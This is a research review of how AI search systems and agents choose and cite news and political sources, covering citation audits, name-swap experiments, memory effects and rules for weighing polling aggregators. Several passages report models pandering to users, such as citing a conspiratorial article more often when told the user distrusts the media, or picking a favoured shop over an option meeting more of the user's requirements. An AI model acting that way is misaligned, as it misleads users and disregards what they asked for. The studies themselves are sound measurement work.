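For *Auditing LLM Editorial Bias in News Media Exposure* (2025), Minici, Consonni and colleagues asked GPT-4o mini, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash for the ten latest articles on each of 24 topics. They repeated this every day for a week in May 2025 and ran the same searches on Google News. By MBFC's ratings, GPT and Claude returned outlets further to the right than Google News did, and Gemini returned outlets slightly further to the left. The results held when the prompt described the reader as left-wing or right-wing.

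The choice of rater changed one of the conclusions. Claude's outlets were slightly less reliable than those on Google News according to MBFC's factual ratings, but all three models' outlets were more reliable than Google News's according to Wikipedia's list of sources. The raters may have disagreed partly because Claude returned more pages from governments and campaign groups, such as the White House and Human Rights Watch.

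*Source Coverage and Citation Bias in LLM-based vs. Traditional Search Engines* (Zhang, Ye and colleagues, 2025) compared six AI search systems with ordinary Google and Bing searches on 55,936 queries, most of them based on search terms trending in July and August 2025. The AI systems were ChatGPT with GPT-5 instant, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Grok 3, Perplexity's Sonar, Copilot and Google's AI Mode. They cited an average of 4.3 pages per answer, while the search engines returned about ten. The sources from all eight leaned left by MBFC's ratings.

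Gemini depended heavily on one aggregator, Wikipedia, which received 41% of its citations to sites that MBFC had rated. In 62% of its answers, Gemini cited only one rated site. If MBFC changed Wikipedia's bias score by one point, Gemini's average bias score would change by 0.41 points even if its citations stayed the same.

Zhang and colleagues also called Grok the least neutral system, because only 16% of its answers had sources with an average score of exactly zero. That measure doesn't distinguish an average of +0.5 from one of −8, so it doesn't show how far Grok's sources leaned.

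For the fourth audit, *Evidence of political bias in search engines and language models before major elections*, Damião, Almeida and colleagues (2026) sent neutral questions to Google, Bing, DuckDuckGo, Yahoo, Copilot and ChatGPT-4o in the week before two elections in 2024. They collected 4,358 pages of search results and 205 chatbot answers, and counted the politicians, parties and issues that appeared in the results, regardless of the source's lean.

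Before the European Parliament election, the radical right's share of mentions in Google's results exceeded its share in the polls by 30 points and its share of media coverage by 17. Before the US election, 83% of the issues in Google's results mattered more to Republican voters. Without the economy, which voters of both parties cared about, the figure was 62%. The other engines were more balanced on issues.

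These results are consistent with the leftward lean of the sources, because a left-leaning newspaper that publishes ten critical articles about a radical-right party adds ten mentions of that party. Damião and colleagues did not measure whether mentions were favourable, so their counts are evidence about which parties and issues get attention.

### Audits from 2026

Newer models have replaced the ones in those audits, but some citation patterns persist. States United's *AI and Elections* examined nearly 1,000 answers from ChatGPT and Google about voting in six states, collected between fall 2025 and the following winter. Wikipedia supplied 12.3% of 3,481 links and was the main source for questions about candidates. ChatGPT mentioned the state's election website in only 39.4% of its answers, and Google did so in 55.6%. Vlahos and colleagues cite a January 2026 report in *The Guardian* that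 the latest ChatGPT model was using Grokipedia, a new rival to Wikipedia, as a source.

After the midterms, Miyazaki and Thompson traced what five models searched for, found and cited in answers about Senate races (*Inside AI's election news diet*, 2026). Claude relied on Wikipedia, and Grok drew heavily on the *New York Times*. Most of Grok's non-neutral answers in the earlier NewsBench test leaned right, so a model can apparently draw on a left-leaning newspaper and still give right-leaning answers. Miyazaki and Thompson also mention MIT's LLM Election Observatory as one of several projects that study how models answer voters' questions.

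Two other studies suggest that citations are a poor guide to the rest of the answer. In ISD's *Chatbots and the Ballot Box* (2026), GPT-5.5 and Gemini were about equally accurate, although they cited very different numbers and kinds of sources. Meta's Muse Spark often cited Facebook and Instagram, but those answers were wrong about as often as its others. Neutral prompts mostly produced links to government sites, while adversarial ones produced links to news outlets.

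The Algorithms+Elections Project's *What does ChatGPT say about the election?* (2026) reports on 160 people in five states who put the same questions to their own ChatGPT accounts in the last days before the midterms. Each person asked twice with ChatGPT's memory of earlier conversations on and twice with it off. Memory moved answers towards the user's party by 0.10 standard deviations, while the sources stayed much the same. An audit of citations alone would have missed this effect, though it is small and the results are preliminary.

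Forum AI tested four chatbots on more than 3,100 questions and reported that their election answers failed on "accuracy, bias, or source selection" 90% of the time. The Star's *Chatbots struggle with news accuracy and sourcing ahead of US midterms* (2026) reports that almost 36% of those answers contained a factual error. At least 54% must therefore have failed only on bias or source selection, which depend more on the graders' standards. Forum AI's test is probably the NewsBench test under another name, since the month, the companies and the number of questions match, so an agent shouldn't count the two as separate findings.

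The chatbots cited government-controlled outlets, such as China's *Global Times* or Russia's RT, in 35% of their answers to foreign policy questions.

### The baseline problem

Whether an agent's citations lean left depends on the baseline, as it does for a news digest. Suppose 45% of its news citations go to outlets on the left, 35% to the center and 20% to the right, a 25-point lead for the left over the right.

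| Baseline | Left's lead in the baseline | The agent's lean |
|---|---|---|
| Equal shares for left and right | 0 points | 25 points left |
| All articles published on the topic | 25 points | None |
| Google News results for the same questions | 40 points | 15 points right |

Those figures are invented, but the audits disagree in the same way. Minici and colleagues found that two models leaned right compared with Google News, which earlier audits had found to lean left, so the models may still have cited more outlets on the left than on the right. Yang describes a similar result from Jaidka and Furniturewala, who found that an AI search tool leaned slightly less left than Google News.

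Damião and colleagues show the same problem with real data. ChatGPT mentioned Europe's radical-right parties more than their poll numbers or past election results would predict, but about as much as the media did. Whether that counts as bias depends on whether a chatbot's mentions should reflect parties' electoral support or their media coverage.

A lean in citations has at least five possible causes. The model may be biased toward certain outlets, or the search index behind it may rank them higher. Some publishers block AI crawlers, the programs that collect pages for these systems. One side may publish more of the relevant reporting. Finally, the ratings may be inaccurate. Each audit can rule out some simple versions of these explanations.

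| Audit | What it treats as neutral | What it can rule out |
|---|---|---|
| Yang | Zero on the Twitter scale | One company's models are the only ones that lean |
| Minici and colleagues | Google News, on the same topics and days | The supply of reporting explains all the differences between systems |
| Zhang and colleagues | Zero on MBFC's scale | Only AI systems lean, and ordinary search engines don't |
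| Damião and colleagues | Polls, past results and media coverage | A live search index explains ChatGPT-4o's mentions, since it had no web access |

Google and Bing also leaned left on the same questions, so the language models can't be the whole cause of the lean. The models may have inherited much of it, since the sites they shared with a search engine were most often that engine's top result. But 37% of all the domains in that study appeared only in the AI systems' citations, so the systems also found or chose many sites that the search engines didn't return.

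Comparing systems also removes rating errors that affect every outlet equally. If MBFC places every outlet one point too far left, the error cancels when researchers subtract Google News's average from a model's. It doesn't cancel if MBFC misjudges only some outlets and one system cites them more than the other. The Twitter scores and MBFC's ratings come from very different methods but agree on the direction of the lean, which makes it less likely that the ratings alone produced it. That agreement doesn't show where the center should be.

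None of the four audits measured the effect of publishers blocking crawlers. Minici and colleagues found that all three models returned the *New York Times* and *The Guardian* less often than Google News did. Blocking is one possible reason, and losing two left-leaning papers would move a model's average to the right. But it can't be the full explanation, because Gemini also returned less of both papers and still leaned slightly further left than Google News. *The Guardian*'s owner had also announced a partnership with OpenAI three months before the test. A better study would record which crawlers each publisher allows, then check whether a model's citations change when those rules change.

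Iceland is a counterexample to the usual left lean. *Curated retrieval versus open web search in public AI information services* (2026) used a national survey to score Icelandic outlets by how their audiences' politics compared with the general population's. In web-search mode, the AI service sent 57% of its matched news references to outlets with right-leaning audiences. It never cited RÚV, the public broadcaster and the country's most widely used news source, in 287 answers. The figures are exploratory, according to the researchers, and don't show why RÚV was missing. Still, the result would be surprising if models simply preferred left-leaning outlets everywhere.

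### Bias to correct, or a by-product of reliability

The American results can be read as evidence of a bias in AI search systems that companies should correct. Very few people choose a system for its sources, and an answer with four citations leaves little room for a second point of view. Yang argues that the systems may need training and ranking methods that explicitly account for political diversity as well as credibility.

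The other reading is that the systems select outlets for reliability, and more of the reliable outlets are on the left. Suppose there are 100 outlets on each side, and raters consider 60 of those on the left and 30 of those on the right reliable. A system that picked at random from the reliable outlets would send two thirds of its citations to the left, regardless of the outlets' politics. If 80% went to the left, reliability would explain only part of the lean.

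Some evidence supports this reading. *MediaRank* (2019) found that the best-ranked news sources in the United States, Britain, Canada and Australia tended to favour liberal parties. Zhang and colleagues trained a program to distinguish sites that only AI systems cited from sites that only search engines returned. A site's popularity and its number of outgoing links were the most useful clues, and MBFC's bias rating was not among the top six. However, MBFC hasn't rated most websites, and the program filled in the missing ratings with an average, which weakens this evidence.

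In Yang's data, OpenAI's models cited the highest share of high-quality outlets and the lowest share of outlets on the left. This doesn't fit a simple version of the explanation, in which a preference for quality pulls systems to the left and the system with the strongest preference leans furthest left. In the test against Google News, GPT-4o mini also returned outlets that were more factual and further to the right. The models' choice of reliable outlets probably explains this. Reuters and the Associated Press, which count as center in Yang's data, supplied 35% of the OpenAI models' news citations.

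A company could therefore reduce the lean without sending readers to worse sources, at least for the news that wire agencies cover. It could also cite the 30 reliable outlets on the right more often, though some stories won't have reliable coverage from both sides. Both approaches depend on someone's list of reliable outlets, and critics on the right dispute those lists too. Testing the lists would require checking a sample of articles for errors without knowing who published them.

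Balancing citations by partisan label would do little to improve an answer about who leads a Senate race, because a conservative newspaper and a liberal one may both have taken their figure from the same polling average.

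## Experiments on why agents prefer one source to another

Experiments can separate the effect of an outlet's name from that of its reporting or its place in the search results, which audits can't do. Researchers give the agent the same articles every time and change one thing, such as the name above an article, the instructions, or what the agent knows about the user.

### The outlet's name and the slant of the text

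*Media Source Matters More Than Content* (Dai, Cao and colleagues, 2025) tests whether models react to an outlet's name or to its writing. It uses pairs of articles from AllSides, one from the left and one from the right, covering 1,340 news events from 2024. For each pair, GPT-4o wrote a question that both articles could answer. People checked 50 of the pairs and found the two articles equally relevant to the question in 94% of them.

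Five models then answered the questions and cited the articles. If L is the number of citations to the left and R the number to the right, their lean is

index = 100 × (L − R) / (L + R).

The last two columns below show how often each model correctly identified whether an article came from the left or the right. Guessing would be right half the time.

| Model | Index | Left's share of citations | Correct from the text alone | Correct from the outlet's name alone |
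|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | +9.2 | 54.6% | 63.6% | 99.8% |
| GPT-4o mini | +6.8 | 53.4% | 58.3% | 97.7% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | +6.7 | 53.3% | 58.6% | 96.3% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | +10.6 | 55.3% | 56.5% | 92.9% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | +5.0 | 52.5% | 54.4% | 81.3% |

All five leaned left. The index can understate the preference, because an answer that cites both articles adds one citation to each side. If 80 of 100 answers cite both and the other 20 split 15 to 5 for the left, the index is only 5.6.

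Six ordinary retrieval programs, which rank texts by how well they match a query, scored between −2.8 and +1.6 on the same pairs, so the articles from the left didn't simply fit the questions better.

Dai and colleagues next hid the outlets' names, and then swapped them so that each article carried the other outlet's name. If the text and the name each add a fixed amount to the index, then

names shown = text + name,
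names hidden = text,
names swapped = text − name.

If a model scores +9 with the names shown, +2 with them hidden and −5 with them swapped, the text contributes 2 points and the name 7. These numbers are invented, but the real results followed the pattern closely. Hiding the names removed much of the lean, and swapping them moved the index further by about the same amount. The models were reacting mainly to names. This fits the table, since they could hardly detect an article's politics without a name.

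A preference of this size explains only a little of what the audits found. In Yang's data, OpenAI's models cited outlets on the left almost 50 times as often as outlets on the right. A preference that splits citations 55 to 45 when the model has one article from each side can't produce that ratio alone. Most of the gap probably comes from which articles reach the model, although newer models may also have stronger preferences.

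### Choosing among three articles

*In Agents We Trust, but Who Do Agents Trust?* (Khan, Amani and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar test with twelve models and 3,855 news events from AllSides. For each event, the model saw one article each from the left, center and right, and had to pick the one with the best journalistic standards. The researchers showed the outlets' names, hid them, or swapped them between two of the three sides.

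Even when the outlets' names were hidden, the models chose articles from right-leaning outlets less often than the others, and showing the names widened the gap. The models chose a right-leaning outlet's article more often when it carried the name of a left-leaning or centrist outlet. Dai and colleagues point out that an outlet could exploit this by publishing partisan articles under a name that models trust.

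The smallest models had weak preferences, and larger models from the same company had stronger ones. Dai and colleagues found the same pattern in two sizes each of GPT-4o and Qwen. Larger models may have learned more about what people think of each outlet. But how often an outlet is mentioned doesn't alone explain the rankings. Khan and colleagues searched ten large collections of training text for documents that mention an outlet together with the phrase "journalistic standards." Fox News appeared in many such documents but ranked low, while CNN and the BBC appeared in few and ranked high.

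In another test, the researchers replaced the names with facts about each outlet, and the models used these facts inconsistently. GPT-4.1 Mini favoured outlets with fewer followers on X when asked directly to rank them, but gave more weight to high follower counts when choosing between articles. Models also responded differently to an outlet's age than to its founding year, though both convey the same information. They were more consistent about journals, always favouring a higher h5-index, a measure of how often researchers cite a journal's recent papers.

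Models don't always recognise a source under another name. GPT-4.1 Nano preferred the Associated Press's fact-checking service in 80% of comparisons when it saw the service's name, but in only 53% when it saw the account handle @apfactcheck, close to the 50% that would mean no preference. An agent that reads social media posts could therefore treat a professional fact-checker much like any other account, or trust an impostor with a convincing name.

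All of these models were small or are now old. The best-known were GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 Mini, and none of the twelve that Khan and colleagues tested had training data from after January 2025. The strongest evidence that agents give more weight to an outlet's name than to its text therefore comes from models that few people would now choose for research.

### Telling a model not to be biased

When Dai and colleagues told the model to be fair, the lean to the left grew in nearly every case. They tried two prompts. One asked for unbiased answers and citations, and the other also told the model to look for political bias in each document first.

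Khan and colleagues used a more specific warning: "Do not be swayed by your preconceived notions about certain news sources." They also told the models to consider only the article's quality. These instructions did little to change the models' choices and sometimes increased their preference for left and center sources.

The models may associate some outlets with neutral reporting, in which case a request for unbiased citations would lead them to cite those outlets more. Neither study tested this, but it would explain why the instruction backfired instead of having no effect.

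More concrete instructions can work. When Khan and colleagues asked GPT-4.1 Nano to choose among Amazon sellers, it picked the cheapest in 48% of cases. When they told it to put price first, that rose to 70%. Unlike "don't be biased", this instruction gave the model something to look for.

*Source Preference in the Wild* (Song, Park and colleagues, 2026) found a similar preference in online shopping. Each of five models chose between two products that met the same requirements, one from a shop it usually favoured and one from a shop it usually avoided. The listings didn't give a price, although the customer had asked for a certain price range. Depending on the model, between 69% and 96% of choices went to the favoured shop.

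| Change | Effect on choices of the favoured shop, in points |
|---|---|
| Tell the model that a shop's web address says nothing about its prices | −1.1 to +1.3 |
| Add the same suitable price to both listings | −2.8 to −28.3 |
| Tell the model that the other shop is usually cheap | −7.4 to −22.5 |

The general warning had almost no effect. Supplying the missing fact helped every model, though some only slightly. The last instruction also worked, but it replaced one preconception with another and could easily have been false. The political equivalent would be telling an agent that a particular conservative newspaper is usually right.

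### What the agent remembers about the user

Many assistants store facts about their users and add them to later conversations. In the midterm experiment, Hagar tested how these facts affect citations by recent models from OpenAI and Anthropic. The ten fixed results for each question were three articles each from the left, center and right, plus one that made a false or conspiratorial claim. For the question about staying informed, that article alleged that polling errors are coordinated partisan fabrication.

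The models worked with either no memory or one of nine short memories, such as "The user identifies as a Republican." One memory was only that the user kept a houseplant, to test whether adding any sentence, even an irrelevant one, would change the citations. Six models each answered five questions ten times under each of the ten conditions, for a total of 3,000 trials.

Hagar scored the first three articles cited in each answer as the number from the right minus the number from the left, divided by the number cited. A model that chose at random would average zero. Without a memory, all six models leaned left, from −0.10 for Claude Fable 5.1 to −0.36 for GPT-6.1 Sol. A score of −0.36 means about one more article from the left than from the right among the first three.

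| Memory | What Hagar measured | Average change | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| User likes an outlet on the left | That outlet is among the first three | +33 points | 29 to 38 |
| User likes an outlet in the center | Same | +33 points | 28 to 37 |
| User likes an outlet on the right | Same | +39 points | 34 to 44 |
| User is a Republican | Balance of the first three | +0.125 | 0.081 to 0.166 |
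| User is a Democrat | Same | −0.035 | −0.072 to 0.002 |
| User distrusts the mainstream media | Same | +0.123 | 0.085 to 0.161 |
| User distrusts the mainstream media | The false article appears anywhere | +6.3 points | 2.7 to 10.0 |

Telling the models that the user liked an outlet had by far the largest effect. When the outlet was on the right, the share of answers in which GPT-6 Astra cited it early rose from 24% to 78%. The Claude models already cited most of the ten results, so they mainly moved the preferred outlet higher up. The user's party mattered less. A memory saying the user was a Republican had the same effect as replacing an article from the left with one from the right in about one answer in five. A memory saying the user was a Democrat had a smaller effect, perhaps because the models already leaned left, and that effect could be due to chance. Saying that the user was a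 college professor or a real estate broker, jobs that each lean towards one party, had no clear effect.

The averages cover large differences between models:

| Model | Preferred outlet on the right, in points | Republican user, balance | Distrustful user, balance | Distrustful user, false article, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | +18 | +0.07 | +0.17 | +30 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | +24 | +0.13 | −0.07 | −6 |
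| Claude Fable 5.1 | +34 | +0.09 | +0.08 | +14 |
| GPT-6 Luna | +50 | +0.08 | +0.14 | 0 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | +54 | +0.24 | +0.19 | 0 |
| GPT-6 Astra | +54 | +0.13 | +0.22 | 0 |

Claude Opus 5.5 cited the false article in 24% of its answers without a memory and in 54% when it had a memory that the user distrusted the media. The three GPT models never cited it. Hagar also counted citations that criticised the article, so these figures don't show how often Claude endorsed its claims. When Hagar analysed the data with a different statistical model, the average increase across the models was no longer distinguishable from zero, so the result for Opus is more secure.

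The distrust memory contained a second sentence, which said the user was developing a theory about problems with the integrity of the midterms. An agent might look up a conspiracy theory to discuss it with someone who has one. The experiment can't show which sentence caused the effect.

Small differences between models could also be noise. The houseplant had no effect on average, but it moved Opus 0.13 towards the right, more than the Republican memory did.

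Hagar's results look stronger than those from the ChatGPT users who asked election questions with memory on and off and got nearly the same sources. A real memory contains many facts, most of them irrelevant to politics, while Hagar gave the models a single, directly relevant one. Hagar also measured only citations, so we don't know whether a memory naming Mediaite, Reuters or Fox News as the user's favourite also changed the models' predictions about who would win the Senate.

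### Earned trust or prejudice

A preference for a source isn't necessarily a fault. A reader who can't check two conflicting reports should believe the outlet with the better record. Suppose outlet A has been right in 80% of its past disagreements with outlet B, so the odds favour A by 4 to 1. If B then links to a court record that is ten times likelier to exist if B is right, the odds become

4 × 1/10 = 0.4,

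and A's chance of being right falls to 29%. Trust is earned if it matches the source's record and gives way to stronger evidence like this. A preference that exceeds the record, or that stays the same whatever the article contains, is a prejudice.

Swapping labels can't show whether an agent is politically biased or reasonably judging a source's reliability, because a sensible reader would also take the label into account. Articles balanced by political rating can still differ in quality. Hagar's results on election fraud included the Brennan Center for Justice, a left-leaning legal research institute, and American Thinker, a conservative opinion site. An agent that cites the first more often may be choosing better evidence. For three of the five questions, Hagar also had to search for extra right-leaning articles because real AI answers had cited too few, and those extra articles may have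 been less useful.

Some of the models' preferences seem to reflect knowledge of the sources. When Khan and colleagues attached journals' names to research papers, models chose the *New England Journal of Medicine* in 96% of comparisons for medical papers but only 19% for computer vision papers. The confusion over an outlet's age looks more like an effect of wording.

Song and colleagues came closer to separating trust from prejudice by measuring how good each option was. They gave twelve models 4,822 requests for products, hotels and research papers, with live search results. A language model that wasn't shown the sources judged which of the user's requirements each result met, and its judgments agreed with people's about as well as people's agreed with each other. The researchers also showed each result in every position on the list.

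They then looked at pairs in which one option met exactly one requirement fewer, and the agent chose only one of the two.

| Source of the worse option | Source of the better option | Agent chose the worse option (median) |
|---|---|---|
| Preferred | Avoided | 68% |
| Neutral | Neutral | 19% |
| Avoided | Preferred | 2% |

The source often influenced the models' choices more than a real difference in quality did. Most of the models preferred Booking.com, while half avoided Expedia, a similar site. Changing only the displayed source also changed the choices. For GPT-5.6 Luna, the same item did 14 to 27 points better when labeled with a preferred source.

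The preferences had some basis, since the models tended to prefer sources whose items met more requirements. The judge also saw only a title and a short excerpt, so it couldn't account for a shop's delivery record or a journal's standards. Even so, a preference for a source should only break ties, and here it led the agents to give up something the user had asked for.

Models trained to choose the better product can learn to favor a shop that usually sells it, even when that shop's product is no better. Song and colleagues trained three small models on 5,000 choices between products from pairs of invented shops, always rewarding the better product. When one shop had the better product 80% of the time in training, the models later picked that shop in 70% to 75% of cases where both products were equally good. With a 50–50 split in training, they showed no preference. Training on a balanced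 split also removed almost all of an existing preference for Amazon.

The same thing could happen with news. If the people who rate a model's answers favour accurate ones, and accurate answers cite certain newspapers more often, the model may learn to prefer those newspapers by name, even for a story they got wrong. No one has tested this with political sources.

### Repetition can outweigh authority

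An agent that judges sources by name should at least resist a weak source that repeats itself. Schuster, Gautam and Markert (*Whose Facts Win?*, 2026) tested this with 13 open-weight models. They invented 7,440 factual conflicts about fictional people, places and organisations, so the models couldn't know the answers, and attributed each version to an invented source. The models generally believed government agencies over newspapers, and newspapers over individuals and social media users.

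The researchers then put one government table against the same claim from social media, presented in three ways:

| How the social media claim appeared | Average shift in the models' preference, in points |
|---|---|
| Twice, from the same user | 30 |
| Twice, from two different users | 34 |
| Once, with two users named as its sources | 6 |

In the first two cases, every model switched to the social media claim. The models responded to the repeated text and almost ignored how many people had made the claim, even though two people who agree are better evidence than one person who says something twice.

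Copies of one polling average could outweigh an official source or an independent poll. Schuster and colleagues told the models to assess credibility and ignore repetition, which helped but usually didn't restore the original preference. Retraining one small model and giving it a similar instruction reduced the effect of repetition by up to 79%. The models had to answer without reasoning first, so stronger agents that work through the evidence may do better.

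### Tests with a known right answer

Measuring whether an agent's trust in a source is justified requires questions with known answers. *DeepStress* (Rousseau, Damnati and Béchet, 2026) is perhaps the most useful test of this kind. It replaces the search engine with a program that writes a new document for each query, so the researchers can control how often the documents are true, how often they are relevant, and how often they appear to come from a trustworthy website. Twelve systems answered 200 questions from each of two collections under seven conditions, for a total of 33,600 runs.

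The scoring rewards caution when the evidence is poor. A right answer earns 1 point and a wrong one 0. An agent that admits it doesn't know earns 1 − ρ, where

ρ = share trustworthy × share relevant × share true.

If half the documents are false and nothing else is wrong with them, admitting ignorance earns half a point, so an agent should answer only if it is more than 50% sure.

Several open-weight agents answered confidently even when their sources had obvious warning signs, such as web addresses from a list of fake news sites. When every document was false, agents still answered many of the easier questions from memory. Memory can help with old facts, but it doesn't contain figures as recent as this week's polling average.

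The design still can't show whether agents rely on reputation too much. Rousseau and colleagues varied one property at a time, so every document from a dubious site was true, and an agent that ignored the warning signs could still get the answer right. A test of trust would need false documents from reputable-looking sites as well as true ones from dubious sites, so that following reputation and following the evidence would lead to different answers. The systems tested were also modest, such as GPT-5 mini.

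Preferring some sources to others can improve search results when the type of source predicts quality. In *Source-Aware Reranking for Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, Koganti and Garrido-Lestache Belinchon (2026) searched 120 health documents and multiplied each document's query-match score by a reliability weight for its type of source. The share of good results among the top five rose from 48% to 72%. But the collection was small, and its labels made the unreliable sources easy to identify. There is no agreed set of reliability weights for political sources.

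*ConflictScore* (2026) reports a much smaller gain in a preliminary test on questions about common misconceptions. When a model first assessed how trustworthy each document was, its score rose only from 85.03 to 85.19. The score was already high, which left little room for improvement.

*Benchmarking and Training Reward Models for Cross-Source Evidence Grounding in Search Agents* (2026) describes instructions for grading how an agent explains a conflict between sources. The agent must name at least two conflicting sources, state which position each supports, and give a principled reason for the source it follows, such as authority, a more recent date, or direct confirmation instead of prediction.

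That works well for the example in the instructions, where a letter from the US Food and Drug Administration approving a drug conflicts with an older blog post. It would help less with two polling averages published on the same morning. They are equally recent and offer the same type of evidence, so only authority is left to separate them, and an agent could pass by naming the more famous site.

### An experiment on aggregators

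None of these experiments tested aggregators as such. Khan and colleagues' list of news outlets includes FiveThirtyEight and AllSides, but the models saw those names attached to ordinary articles. The models never had to choose between two averages or decide how to handle an accusation of bias.

An experiment could use invented Senate races. For each race, the researchers would choose the true margin and generate polls around it, including some from party-aligned firms. They would use different rules to calculate two averages of the polls, and ask an agent who is leading and by how much. Because they chose the true margin, they would know which average was closer. They could also run hundreds of races with independent errors, which real elections don't provide.

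They would vary four things:

| What changes | Versions | What it would reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Name on each average | RealClearPolitics, Silver Bulletin or an unknown site | Whether the agent has a source preference |
| Which name has the better average | Either one | Whether the preference follows accuracy |
| Accusation of bias | None, one article, or five copies of it | How much weight the agent gives to accusations and repetition |
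| List of polls and weights | Shown or hidden | Whether the agent checks the inputs when it can |

Detecting a 10-point difference between two versions takes about 400 trials of each, at the usual 5% significance and 80% power. Every trial counts towards all four comparisons, so around 1,200 trials, fewer than Hagar ran, would be enough for the main effects. Testing combinations, such as whether an accusation matters more for one site than another, would take more trials.

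A capable model may notice that the candidates in invented races don't exist. To avoid this, the researchers could repeat the test with saved pages from the 2026 midterms, using models trained before the results came in. But the figures for those races shared an error in the Republicans' favour, so a preference for whichever site had the more Democratic figures would look like good judgement.

The most informative comparison would be how often the agent uses a site's average when that average is better than the alternative and when it is worse. If the agent uses RealClearPolitics' average 30% of the time in both cases, it is avoiding the name. If it uses that average 80% of the time when it is better and 20% when it is worse, it is judging the polls. Hiding the list of polls would then show how the agent chooses when it has only the site's name.

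## Rules an agent could follow, compared

An agent needs a rule for judging an aggregator by more than its name. It could exclude aggregators accused of bias, treat all aggregators alike, cite equal numbers of sources from the left and the right, weight aggregators by their measured accuracy, or examine an aggregate's inputs and report a range.

Suppose a user asks who is leading a Senate race, and twelve recent polls exist. Eight come from unaligned firms and have the Democrat ahead by an average of 3 points, or D+3. Four come from Republican-aligned firms and average a tie, or D+0. Site A, which critics accuse of favouring Republicans, publishes a plain average of all twelve:

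(8 × 3 + 4 × 0) / 12 = 2.

Site B, which nobody has accused of anything, leaves out the aligned firms and shows D+3.

### Excluding accused aggregators

Under this rule, the agent ignores any aggregator that critics have publicly accused of partisan bias. It drops Site A and answers D+3. The agent doesn't have to investigate anything, and it loses little when a good substitute exists. Here, Site A's figure was only a point away from the other one.

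This rule lets accusers decide what the agent may use. A Republican could truthfully complain that Site B leaves out polls favourable to the Republican candidate, and once that complaint is online, the agent has no source left. In the invented example above, the rule discards 80% of unbiased aggregators because critics have accused them. It also gives campaigns an easy way to keep the agent from using a polling average they dislike.

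A rule of avoiding aggregators accused of partisan bias would have failed badly in September 2026. RealClearPolitics, which faced such accusations, had kept Wedgewood's invented polls out of its averages, while Silver Bulletin, FiftyPlusOne and Decision Desk HQ had included them. An agent following the rule would have avoided RealClearPolitics and relied on averages that contained fake polls.

### Treating all aggregators alike

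An agent could instead give every aggregator it finds the same weight. The average of Sites A and B is then D+2.5. This rule prevents a model's preference for certain names from affecting the weights, and a reader can easily check the arithmetic.

But weighting the two sites equally weights the polls unequally, because the eight unaligned polls are in both averages and the four aligned ones are only in Site A's. The aligned polls get a sixth of the total weight, half of their share on Site A, although nobody decided that they deserve less.

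Equal treatment fails when someone creates more sites. Suppose three new websites each average only the four aligned polls and show a tie. The mean of the five sites is then D+1, so the agent's answer has moved by 1.5 points even though pollsters have done no new interviews. An agent that traced the figures to their sources would notice this, but if it then discounted the new sites, it would no longer be treating all aggregators alike.

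### Citing equal numbers from left and right

A left–right balance rule requires the agent to cite as many sources from the left as from the right, according to some bias rating. This is a reasonable protection for questions of opinion. In Hagar's experiment, all six models' first citations leaned left by default, and the rule would have corrected this. Anyone can check whether an agent follows the rule by counting its citations from each side.

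With polling averages, it isn't clear whether to balance sites or pollsters. If the agent balances sites, with Site A as the source from the right, it has to treat Site B as the source from the left, although Site B has no politics, and the answer is again D+2.5. If it balances pollsters, giving half the weight to the four aligned firms and half to the other eight, it gets D+1.5. This is lower than either site's figure because the aligned firms now have more influence than they had on the site accused of favouring them.

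The more serious failure is false balance. In the days after the 2020 election, some articles suggested that Trump could still win. An agent that cited one of those for every article reporting Joe Biden's victory would have made a settled result look open. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), a public description of how the company wants its models to behave, instead told models to give each view attention in proportion to its "level of acceptance and evidential support." To apply that standard, an agent has to assess the evidence, not just count articles.

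### Weighting by measured accuracy

An agent could weight each aggregator in inverse proportion to its past mean squared error. This rewards a site for being right, whatever its politics. Suppose Site A had RealClearPolitics' record in the 2024 presidential election and Site B had Silver Bulletin's. Their errors would be 1.6 and 2.5 points, and Site A would get

(1/1.6²) / (1/1.6² + 1/2.5²) = 71%

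of the weight, for an answer of D+2.3. In the 2026 House vote, both sites missed by 4.4 points. Adding that election reduces Site A's share to 54% and changes the answer to D+2.5. Weights that move this much after one election are mostly noise.

A longer record may not help either. Suppose Site A is always exactly 1 point more favourable to Republicans than Site B, and let m be the signed error of the midpoint between them. Site A's error is then m − 0.5 and Site B's is m + 0.5. The difference between their squared errors is

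(m − 0.5)² − (m + 0.5)² = −2m.

Site A does better whenever m is positive, meaning the midpoint between the two sites overstates the Democrat. Over many elections, the comparison depends only on the average of m, so it measures which way the polls have erred, not which site chooses polls more carefully.

An agent that learned from 2024 to prefer whichever polling average was more favorable to Trump would have kept that preference in 2026, when the polls underestimated the Democrats. The rule also doesn't work for encyclopedias and news digests, because there is no election result to score them against.

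### Opening the inputs and reporting the range

The remaining option is for the agent to open the aggregator's list of polls, compute the average with and without the disputed ones, and report both. Here the average is D+2 with them and D+3 without them.

The 1-point difference is smaller than the usual shared error, which is about 2 points in national polls and usually more in a single state race. If the typical error is 3 points, a 2-point lead gives the Democrat a 75% chance of winning and a 3-point lead gives an 84% chance. The answer therefore barely depends on the dispute. Site A's critics and defenders could both accept that the Democrat leads by 2 or 3 points, in averages that often miss by at least that much.

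This rule doesn't require the agent to decide whether Site A is biased. Critics who dispute polls can change the answer only by as much as those polls change the average, whereas under the exclusion rule they can get the whole site removed.

This rule takes longer to follow, and many sites don't publish their weights. Readers may also mistake "2 to 3 points" for a margin of error, when it shows only the effect of one decision about which polls to include. The rule also fails when nobody has disputed the bad inputs. An agent that checked the inputs of a polling average in the summer of 2026 could have found a Wedgewood poll there and kept it in both calculations.

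### When the dispute changes the leader

If every poll were 2.5 points worse for the Democrat, the unaligned firms would average D+0.5, the aligned firms would average R+2.5, and Site A would show R+0.5. The disputed polls would still move the average by 1 point, but the rules would no longer all show the same candidate ahead.

| Rule | Original polls | Polls 2.5 points worse for the Democrat |
|---|---|---|
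| Exclude accused aggregators | D+3 | D+0.5 |
| Treat all aggregators alike | D+2.5 | Tie |
| Balance left and right, counting sites | D+2.5 | Tie |
| Balance left and right, counting pollsters | D+1.5 | R+1 |
| Weight by accuracy in 2024 | D+2.3 | R+0.2 |
| Open the inputs and report the range | D+2 to D+3 | R+0.5 to D+0.5 |

An agent should not name a leader here. It could write: "The race is too close to call. Twelve recent polls put the Republican ahead by half a point on average. Without four polls from Republican-aligned firms, the Democrat leads by half a point. Averages like these often miss by 3 points or more."

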